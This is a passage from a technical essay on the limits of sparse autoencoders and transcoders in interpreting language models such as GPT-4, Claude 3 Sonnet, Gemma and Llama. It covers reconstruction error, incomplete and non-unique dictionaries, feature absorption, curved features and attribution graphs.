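When the 16-million-latent SAE's reconstruction replaced GPT-4's original activation, it recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 2.0, and zeroing the activation raises it to 12.0. An SAE that recovers 98.2 percent of the difference gives a loss of 2.18. Loss falls slowly as training compute increases. If ten times the compute lowers loss by 8 percent, lowering it from 2.18 to 2.0 takes about ten times the compute.

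An SAE also minimises squared distance, which treats every direction alike, while the later layers may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the second entry records whether the sentence contains a negation. An SAE that drops this entry has a squared error of 1 out of a squared length of 101, or about 1 percent, but its reconstruction no longer distinguishes "safe" from "not safe". Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, describe this as a mismatch between the distance SAEs minimise and the distance that reflects changes in the model's predictions.

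Researchers have disagreed about whether SAE errors are unusually harmful for their size. As Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) recount in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction hurt predictions more than a random change of the same size. In later experiments, the SAE's error was no more harmful than a change along the difference between two real activations. Later layers probably respond little to random directions, because real activations rarely vary along them, but do respond to the directions in which SAE errors lie. If so, SAE errors are about as damaging as other realistic changes, and they still can't be neglected.

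How well an SAE's reconstructions can replace a model's activations also depends on the layer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, tested this at different layers of Llama-3-8B. At later layers the reconstructions were better, and the rest of the model amplified the remaining errors less. The layer mattered much less in GPT-2 small. If GPT-4 resembles Llama, the 10 percent figure may make the SAE look better than it would at an earlier layer, because its errors passed through only the last sixth of the layers. The SAE also replaced activations at just one layer, while a full account of the model would need dictionaries at many.

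### What the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries missed

The figures for GPT-4 say how much is missing but not what. Templeton and colleagues came closer to answering that for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAEs left up to 35 percent of the variance unexplained, and many of the latents in the larger dictionaries did nothing:

| Latents in the dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.03 million |
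| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones. OpenAI's SAE on GPT-4 had more live latents than the largest dictionary, with less than half as many latents in total. Both teams counted a latent as dead if it was inactive for 10 million tokens, so a different training method could have avoided many of the dead latents.

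The team looked for specific gaps by checking whether the dictionaries had latents for each London borough. Sonnet could list all the boroughs when asked, and it could name tens of streets in many areas. For each concept in tests of this kind, the researchers gave the model a short prompt naming the concept and took the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet wrote explanations of those latents, and a person judged whether any explanation referred specifically to the concept. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

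The test could have missed a suitable latent that ranked sixth, and the raters accepted some fairly loose matches (an explanation about mid-20th-century physicists would just qualify for Richard Feynman if it singled him out). The dictionary could also represent a missing borough through several broader latents. Still, the model clearly knew about places for which nobody could find a latent.

### The price of rare concepts

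Boroughs go missing fairly predictably, because dictionaries tend to lack latents for rarer concepts. By the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If 65 percent of the latents died, as in the largest Sonnet dictionary, the SAE would need about 2.9 billion latents in total. With OpenAI's 7 percent, it would need about 1.1 billion. Each latent has one encoder weight and one decoder weight for every dimension of the activation, so a billion latents for a 10,000-dimensional residual stream would have about 20 trillion weights for a single layer.

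The SAE would also need enough examples of each concept. A concept that occurs once per billion tokens appears only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens that OpenAI used. If each latent needs a fixed number of examples, training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features. Even testing such a dictionary would be awkward. A latent for this concept has only about a 1 percent chance of firing in a sample of 10 million tokens, so by the usual standard researchers would count nearly all such latents as dead.

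Explained variance is a poor guide to these omissions. Koriagin and colleagues found that an SAE can reuse a limited store of activations many times with almost no loss of explained variance. Their dictionary with about 128,000 latents came within half a percentage point of its best result with 160 million distinct activations. If the samples were independent, the chance that a once-in-a-billion feature never appears in such a store would be

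$$(1 - 10^{-9})^{160{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.85$$

An SAE cannot learn a feature that is absent from its training data, however long it trains. Missing such a feature barely changes the score, because the feature contributes almost nothing to the average token. This matters for safety because the concepts people most want to find may be ones the model rarely uses.

### Dark matter

If rare concepts accounted for all of the error, larger dictionaries would eventually remove it. Engels and colleagues tested whether the error, which some researchers call dark matter, looks like features the SAE has not yet learned. They used existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

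If an SAE has no latent for a feature, the feature's direction will appear in the SAE's error whenever the feature is present. If the model represents the feature linearly, a linear map can read it from the original activation and predict that part of the error. So the researchers fitted the best linear map from activations to errors, and split each error into the part the map predicted and the remainder.

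The linear map typically explained about half of the error, though the share ranged from 15 to 72 percent. In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, larger dictionaries at the same sparsity reduced only the predictable part of the error, while the part the map could not predict stayed roughly constant. The curve fitted to the total error levelled off above the unpredictable part, which suggests that some predictable error would remain even in a very large dictionary. In other layers, the unpredictable part fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew, but the researchers had fewer SAEs for those layers.

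They then trained a new SAE on each part of the error from one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the other, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences support the distinction, but they are modest, and the unpredictable part may still contain some ordinary features. Both parts raised the model's prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size, so researchers cannot dismiss the unpredictable part as harmless noise.

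Adding latents can thus capture missing features, though the frequency rule implies that this takes many more latents. It probably can't remove the rest of the error, at least in the layers where that error stayed constant. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones, which makes a sudden improvement on those tokens at the next size up less likely.

### When one feature absorbs many latents

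Some of the structure that SAEs miss may be curved, like Dan Balsam's circle of weekdays. Such multi-dimensional features are called feature manifolds. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explains how they could cause SAEs to waste latents as well as leave errors.

An SAE with the standard penalty on the sum of latent strengths can rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 with four latents, pointing up, down, left and right. A point at 45 degrees needs two of them, each at strength 0.71, for a sum of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced latents, that point needs only one at strength 1, and the largest sum for any point is 1.08. With 24 latents, the largest sum is 1.01. Each increase lowers the loss a little, but the extra latents only divide the same circle more finely.

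If every feature were a single direction, the best use of a new latent would always be the most common feature without one, much as the frequency rule describes. With curved features, the SAE may reduce its loss more by slicing a common circle again. The model assumes that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that n latents reduce the loss on any one feature to n^−β. One more latent on feature i then lowers the total loss by about

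$$p_i\,\beta\,n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$$

where p_i is the feature's frequency and n_i its number of latents. The best allocation makes this gain equal across features, so n_i is proportional to p_i^{1/(1+β)}. If β is larger than α, slicing soon stops paying and the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents N. If β is smaller than α, a few common features take most of the latents, and the number found grows only as

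$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so a hundred times as many latents would find only about 25 times as many features. In a simulation where just one very common feature was curved, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. The loss still fell smoothly, so a scaling curve alone would not reveal the problem.

Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows α or β. They measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause the problem. They estimated α at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly firing frequencies fall from common to rare latents in two SAEs for Gemma 2. But they report slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, and they define the slope as −(1+α), which would make α negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. Both estimates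 of α are weak evidence because they assume that latents match features one to one.

Their experiments give better reasons to doubt that the problem is common. Real features vary in intensity, which fills in the hollow shape. When the researchers let the distance from the centre vary, the SAEs used only about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, and more latents brought almost no benefit. The researchers also checked the Gemma SAEs for slicing. Cutting one shape into thin slices would give many latents nearly identical directions, but few live latents had such neighbours. On present evidence, curved features probably do not take up most of the latents in a language model's dictionary.

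Curvature in a model's activations may leave some error that larger dictionaries can't remove. Zaher and colleagues fitted scaling laws to 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The shape of a layer's activations helped predict how quickly the error fell as dictionaries grew, and did so better than the layer's depth alone. They also trained SAEs on 150 artificial shapes, varying the number of dimensions and the curvature separately. With more dimensions, each increase in dictionary size reduced the error less, and with more curvature, more error remained at the largest size. Most Gemma layers had too few dictionary sizes to estimate the error that would remain however large the dictionary became, but the estimates for the other layers followed the same pattern.

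Applying a scaling law from one layer to others is risky. OpenAI's law describes a late layer of GPT-4, but earlier work that Zaher and colleagues cite found that activations have the most dimensions in the middle layers, where Anthropic trained its Sonnet dictionaries.

### Whether better architectures change the picture

Defenders of SAEs can reply that these limits belong to early designs, and that better designs have reduced the error before. Gao and colleagues found that TopK had lower error than the standard ReLU design at the same sparsity, and that its advantage grew with dictionary size. Methods that train on fewer activations or keep more latents alive also make better use of the same training budget.

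The more recent gains in reconstruction look smaller. On the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32 active latents, Koriagin and colleagues compared TopK with BatchTopK, a later variant that fixes only the average number of active latents. The two explained 68.1 and 68.0 percent of the variance. The researchers also fitted a scaling law for BatchTopK:

$$\mathrm{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

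EV is the explained variance, D is the number of latents, and N_eff is the amount of training data, with repeated data counted less. (These α and β are unrelated to the ones used for curved features.) The two subtracted terms approach zero as the dictionary and the data grow, so EV approaches a ceiling, E_∞, of 76.0 percent. The best SAE, with about 128,000 latents, reached 72.0 percent. If the fit holds, unlimited latents and data would add only four points and leave 24 percent of the variance unexplained.

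JumpReLU, a design that gives each latent its own threshold, explained 76.3 percent, slightly above that ceiling, with only about 32,000 latents. But it used about 100 active latents per token, three times as many, so the comparison can't show that the design itself is better. It does show that the ceiling depends on sparsity, since tripling the active latents gained more than the fit predicts from any increase in dictionary size. This is consistent with OpenAI's law, in which the floor on error falls as more latents are active.

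Too many active latents can mix features together, which can make them harder to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report separate results for reconstruction, sparsity, loss when the model runs on the reconstruction, and how well latents distinguish concepts. In the SAEs of Koriagin and colleagues, for example, the two larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better as the training data became more varied, but they also showed more feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a more specific one covers.

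Engels and colleagues kept a trained dictionary but replaced its encoder with a slower algorithm that searches for a better combination of latents for each activation. This cut the unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the part that a linear map could not predict almost unchanged. Using the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model worked somewhat better. They could predict 4 to 14 percent of that remaining part, which suggests that some of it has a structure that one-layer dictionaries cannot capture.

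Better designs have made dictionaries more efficient and may do so again. They have done less to lower the floor on reconstruction error. The easiest way to lower that floor is to give up some of the sparsity that makes SAEs readable.

### Models newer than GPT-4

Several of these measurements already come from models newer than GPT-4, though mostly from small ones:

| Model | Latents | Active per token | Variance explained |
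|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 to 34 million | under 300 | at least 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BatchTopK | 128,000 | 32 | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JumpReLU | 32,000 | about 100 | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, TopK | 32,000 | fixed | 79.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, TopK | 32,000 | fixed | 74.3% |

Only the two Qwen3 rows allow a fair comparison of model sizes. The other rows differ in layer, sparsity or training data, so Sonnet's lower figure does not by itself show that a larger model is harder to decompose. Sonnet, which Anthropic released in March 2024, is also the only model in the table that its developer sold as a commercial product.

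Goodfire has not published a reconstruction error for its SAE on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking, so that SAE cannot be used to extend either trend. A useful test would train dictionaries of several sizes on such a model, run the model on the reconstructed activations, and express the drop in performance as lost training compute, as OpenAI did. A result much better than GPT-4's 10 percent for a similar number of latents would be good evidence that the share of activity left out does not have to grow with the model.

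## Whether the features are the model's own parts

Even if a dictionary rebuilt a frontier model's activations almost perfectly, its latents could be either the units the model itself computes with or one of many convenient ways to divide up its activity. If they are the model's own units, training a larger dictionary on a larger model would bring people closer to a full list of the model's parts. Otherwise, it would give them a more detailed description, and another training run might produce a different one.

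The difference matters for safety. Paulo and Belrose (2025) recall in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that some researchers hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check claims such as that the model will never lie. This only works if the listed features are the model's own. Otherwise, the lack of a latent for some kind of lie is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

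*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The missing London boroughs show that Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was incomplete. Dictionaries for smaller models also do badly on uniqueness and atomicity.

### Training the same dictionary twice

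The simplest test of uniqueness is to train an SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose did this on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs had about 32,000 latents and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. An algorithm then paired the latents of the two SAEs to maximize their average cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42 percent of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did.

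The share of latents without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the latents in a given one still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 at predicting where it fired. The latent paired with it in a second SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words.

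Agreement also fell as dictionaries grew, which is discouraging for frontier models. Llama's lower figure may reflect its larger dictionary more than the size of the model. ReLU SAEs with the standard penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found more than 90 percent overlap between small ReLU dictionaries for GPT-2. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 used TopK and had 16 million latents, so I would expect low agreement there, although Paulo and Belrose tested nothing close to that size.

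More training data increases the overlap between SAEs' latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, 2 percent of the latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 percent did after 50 million. Yet even the SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference. Two SAEs can therefore be almost equally good at reconstruction and have hardly any latents in common.

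Ghosh and colleagues also prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually find the same latents as one trained on all of it. But the proof assumes that every optimal dictionary contains the same features, which is the point in dispute. More data alone also doesn't seem to make SAEs agree fully. The Pythia SAEs had about 244,000 training tokens per latent and still agreed on only 42 percent of their latents, while the GPT-4 SAE had about 2,500 tokens per latent.

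*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) suggests a less damaging interpretation of the disagreement. In one experiment on artificial data, 80 known features were spread across the whole space and another 20 lay in one plane. SAEs with different starting weights nearly always recovered the 80. A latent for one of the 20 had only about a 25 percent chance of reappearing in another run, although the runs partly agreed on the plane. According to Ghosh and colleagues' summary, the paper also found that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. If so, results from two runs differ less than the 42 percent suggests. But researchers usually label individual latents, not planes, and many of those labels would still change from run to run.

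### What the extra latents are

A larger dictionary might capture concepts that a smaller one missed, or it might only divide the same concepts more finely. Bricken and colleagues saw the second case in their one-layer model, where a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded plain text. To tell the two cases apart, Leask and colleagues developed a method called stitching, which adds a single latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries new information. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now counted twice.

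"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2 small, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536, by adding latents from the larger SAE to the smaller one. Latents that had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. There were 657 of these, or 43 percent of the larger SAE. One fires on the phrase "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The other 57 percent mostly repeated or refined what the smaller SAE already contained.

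Some of the refined latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined them. Combining latents can lower the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" as two directions of length 1 at right angles. If each has its own latent, the standard penalty for a blue square is 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent for blue squares, pointing halfway between the two directions, reconstructs the same activation at strength √2, which reduces the penalty to about 1.41. With three colours and three shapes, six latents would describe everything the model represents, but an SAE with room for nine can lower its loss by learning every combination.

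Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from parts that included science, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

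This evidence against atomic latents is limited, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions. Much of what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists may be in the remainder. A model could also use its representation of Einstein as a single unit and still give it a direction close to those of related concepts, because it treats them similarly. But the parts the meta-SAE found closely resembled latents that smaller SAEs had learned directly from the model's activations, so the same activity has at least two readable descriptions at different levels of detail.

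Leask and colleagues did not test dictionaries as large as Anthropic's. If their findings hold at that size, the 12 million live latents for Claude 3 Sonnet are a mixture of new concepts, finer versions of old ones and combinations, and their number is a poor measure of how many concepts Sonnet has.

### Absorption and the word "short"

The earlier example of feature absorption, a latent for numbers that doesn't fire on dates, was made up. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied real cases using the first letter of a word, where the correct answer is known. In one SAE for an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to detect words starting with S. It fires on most such words but not on "short", even though the model can spell "short" and a linear probe easily detects the S.

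Latent 1085, which fires on "short" and its variants, supplies the "starts with S" information instead. Its direction has a similarity of 0.12 to the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as 6510 normally fires, so it adds about the same amount of "starts with S" to the activation. When Chanin and colleagues switched off latent 1085, the model's preference for the correct letter fell far more than when they switched off any other latent. When they first removed the S component from its direction, switching it off had no significant effect. The model therefore uses the information that "short" starts with S, but in the SAE that information is part of the latent for "short".

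They reproduced the problem with artificial data. They made four features at right angles and gave an SAE four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. Then they made one feature, present 5 percent of the time, occur only with another that was present 25 percent of the time, just as "short" occurs only with "starts with S". This time, the SAE learned a latent for the general feature that did not activate when the specific one was present.

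The penalty explains why. With one honest latent for each of the two features, the average cost is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the general latent fires only on the 20 percent of cases without the specific feature, and the specific latent represents both features at strength √2. The average cost becomes

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27$$

Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training prefers the misleading dictionary.

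This is the clearest evidence that SAEs can learn latents that don't match the model's own features, because the true features are known and the SAE misses them even under ideal conditions. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure probably underestimates the problem because it only counts cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent clearly fires in its place. First letters are a simple concept, but many concepts that matter for safety also have special cases. A latent for deception might not fire on one particular kind of deception, and nobody would notice from the examples where it does fire.

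### Dictionaries for networks that learned nothing

If latents reflect what a model has learned, an SAE trained on a model with random weights should look much worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random ones. In the first, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same average and spread as the original weights. In the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input. The third used the models' weights from before training. As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a word had no consistent representation.

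A language model described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the latent had fired on highlighted tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures such as explained variance were often similar too. Loss recovered was not a useful comparison, because a random model predicts text very poorly with or without an SAE.

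In the smallest models, random weights gave lower interpretability scores than trained weights, which fits the large difference Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer model. The gap narrowed as models grew. So a score that was informative in 2023 may be much less informative for a large model, and high scores on a frontier model aren't enough to show that the method carried over.

A random network can produce readable latents because text has a sparse structure before any model processes it. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a long list of mostly zeros recording which words or topics are present, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

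$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The list z is unchanged and only the directions are new, so an SAE can still recover z. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may even make activations sparser, but they did not determine which effect matters more in transformers.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random models, in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random models, where most latents responded to only one token or a few. The Sonnet latent that fires on coding errors in several programming languages is therefore much better evidence of learned structure than a high average score. Heap and colleagues stress that they are criticising the scores and not claiming that SAEs learn nothing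 from trained models.

A study of a frontier model could include the same comparison. It would randomly redraw the model's weights with the same average and spread, train an SAE on the randomized model with the same recipe, and report how much better the SAE trained on the real model does, along with a measure of abstractness at each layer. The spread should match because the untrained starting weights made a less similar comparison. This would require running the randomized copy and training a second SAE, but not training another large model. The study should also include an SAE whose directions stay close to their random starting values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that this kind scored nearly as well as a normal one. Templeton and colleagues compared Sonnet's latents with its neurons, which answers a different question.

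### A circle cut into pieces

So far I have assumed that each of the model's own features is a single direction, but some may be curves or surfaces, such as the circle of weekdays that Dan Balsam described. No single latent could match such a feature, however well the SAE was trained.

In May 2026, Goodfire published a study of how SAEs handle such shapes. The full paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), first shows that the shapes affect the model's predictions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for days, colours, temperatures and ages formed smooth curves or surfaces. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the centre of one group to the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly.

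An SAE can represent a circle in several ways. It can use a small fixed group of latents as coordinates for the whole circle (capture), give each part of the circle its own latent (shattering), or spread the circle over many partly overlapping latents (dilution). In artificial data with 48 known shapes, the result depended on how many latents could be active at once. Capture worked best at around four. With fewer, the SAE shattered the shapes, and with many more, it diluted them.

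Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on a middle layer of Llama and kept those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. On average, these SAEs needed far more latents for each shape than the shape had dimensions, so they fall in the diluted range. On the circle of weekdays, individual latents covered particular days, but the boundaries between the latents depended on the type of SAE. TopK SAEs divided the space by angle, while SAEs with the standard penalty divided it along straight lines. The model was the same each time, so at least the boundaries came from the method.

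Geometry could also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can rebuild any point on a circle. If a second run finds three latents rotated 60 degrees from the first three, it rebuilds the circle equally well, but the highest cosine similarity between a latent in one set and a latent in the other is cos 60° = 0.5. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the two runs would share no latents. Bhalla and colleagues argue that curved features naturally cause this kind of instability, but they do not measure how much of the real disagreement curved features account for.

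A dictionary can still help people find the shapes. The researchers grouped latents by whether they fired together more or less often than their separate firing rates would predict. This recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed an unexpected one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions failed. In its plain-language account, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire describes directions as still useful but says it is building new architectures to find shapes more efficiently.

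It is less clear how common such shapes are. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". The paper is more careful, and says in a footnote that its term for these shapes, "manifold", is partly a hope. Days and temperatures are also concepts one would expect to vary smoothly. Nobody has shown that most of what a model represents takes such shapes, and an 8-billion-parameter model may not be typical of frontier models.

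### Making the runs agree

Better training can reduce some of the disagreement. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, multiply each latent's encoder and decoder directions together entry by entry and add up the results, which gives what they call an alignment score. If a single latent rebuilds an activation perfectly, with no offsets, the score has to be 1. For an activation x that is α times the decoder direction d, the encoder direction e must satisfy

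$$\alpha d = (e \cdot \alpha d)\,d, \quad \text{so} \quad e \cdot d = 1$$

In ordinary SAEs, many latents score near 1, but a substantial fraction score near 0. The low-scoring latents tend to be harder to interpret and less likely to reappear in another run. Brzozowski and Chung fix the score at 1 for every latent by adjusting the encoder direction throughout training. On Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this nearly eliminated dead latents, improved reconstruction and made separate runs agree more. They acknowledge that the method may not work as well on larger models.

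Agreement between runs is necessary for a unique list of parts, but it does not show that the parts are the model's. Brzozowski and Chung report that an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, appeared stable only because its runs began from the same starting values. Google DeepMind also used one random seed for all its Gemma Scope SAEs, so Paulo and Belrose suspect that another group's success in matching latents across layers depended on that choice. Even runs with independent starting values could agree because the training method favors the same arbitrary solution each time. Absorption, for example, lowers the loss whatever the starting weights, so two runs could both learn a latent for S that ignores "short".

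Nested (Matryoshka) dictionaries reduce absorption but help less with geometry. Each of their latents is still a single direction, and Bhalla and colleagues included them among the five types they tested.

### Useful without being unique

Many researchers no longer expect a unique dictionary. Paulo and Belrose think an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, and Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. This is reasonable because different descriptions of the same thing can both be accurate, just as a place on a map can be given by latitude and longitude or by distance and bearing from a town. The Golden Gate Bridge latent changed Claude's behaviour whether or not another training run would have found it.

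Researchers can still find a latent, test its effects and rely on what they learn about it, but they can't draw conclusions from the dictionary as a whole. They can't count latents to learn how many concepts a model has, or treat the absence of a latent as proof that the model lacks the concept. Training several dictionaries with different seeds and sizes would help, since each is likely to contain some readable latents that the others lack. But a larger dictionary wouldn't be enough for a developer to show that a frontier model has no representation of some dangerous plan, because the plan could be spread over several latents or absorbed into one with a harmless label.

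## How far features explain a computation from prompt to answer

A dictionary that is incomplete and partly arbitrary could still help people explain how a model reached a particular answer. To do this, they need to know which latents acted on which others. An SAE alone doesn't show this because it decomposes activations, not the steps between them.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the steps from prompt to answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. They produced convincing explanations of some individual answers, but the method gave them little insight into most of the prompts they tried.

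### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output using only a few active latents. Researchers can therefore replace the block with the transcoder and study how the latents in one layer affect those in the next.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

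$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a^ℓ lists the strengths of that layer's latents, and ŷ^ℓ is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises the squared error, summed over layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty levels off as a latent gets stronger, so it should shrink strong latents less than the standard SAE penalty does.

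The cross-layer design makes explanations shorter. Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, and a separate transcoder for each layer needs a new latent each time. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with latents in the first layer.

A cross-layer transcoder can also leave out steps that matter. Suppose a model infers Texas from Dallas at one layer and Austin from Texas at a later one. A faithful transcoder needs a latent for each step, but a single Dallas latent that writes both conclusions could produce the same outputs with fewer active latents, so the sparsity penalty may favour it. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in their Copenhagen example, where per-layer transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing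 each other. The cross-layer transcoder leaves out this loop, so its shorter explanation is wrong if the loop exists in the model.

Replacing all of a model's MLPs with transcoders gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million latents chose the same next token as the original 50 percent of the time. The test excluded easy tokens by including only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence.

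A replacement model that is wrong half the time does not reliably show how the original reached a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back in as constants and fix the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) at their values in the original model. These corrections guarantee that the local model reproduces the original's output exactly, so the match is not evidence that the transcoder found the right mechanism.

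### Building and pruning a graph

An attribution graph shows how the parts of the local replacement model affect each other on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where a_s is the strength of the source and w adds up all the direct routes by which its output reaches the target's input. With everything else frozen, these effects are linear, so a latent's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

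For a made-up example, suppose a Dallas latent is active at strength 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0). An attention head, one of the units that move information between tokens, carries three-quarters of this to the last token. A Texas latent there reads in the direction (0.8, 0.6), so the edge is

2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.2.

If the transcoder's error at the last token is (0.5, 0.5), it contributes another 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 to the Texas latent's input. The total is then 1.9, and more than a third of it comes from an error that nobody can interpret. In the graph, the three-quarters is also fixed, so the graph does not explain why the head moved that much.

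Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of each edge and rescale the inputs to every node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of weights, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If Dallas latents supply 60 percent of the input to a Texas latent, and the Texas latent supplies 50 percent of the input to a latent that promotes "Austin", the path has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. A direct edge of 0.1 from the Dallas latents to the "Austin" latent would raise the total influence to 0.4. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

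A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so people sort latents with similar roles into groups by hand. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed.

Finally, researchers test the graph on the original model by suppressing or strengthening a group of latents and checking what changes. Part of this test is nearly circular. When the attention patterns stay frozen, one latent's direct effect on another has to match the graph, because the effect and the graph come from the same weights. The informative results are the indirect effects further along and the change in the model's answer.

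### From Dallas to Austin

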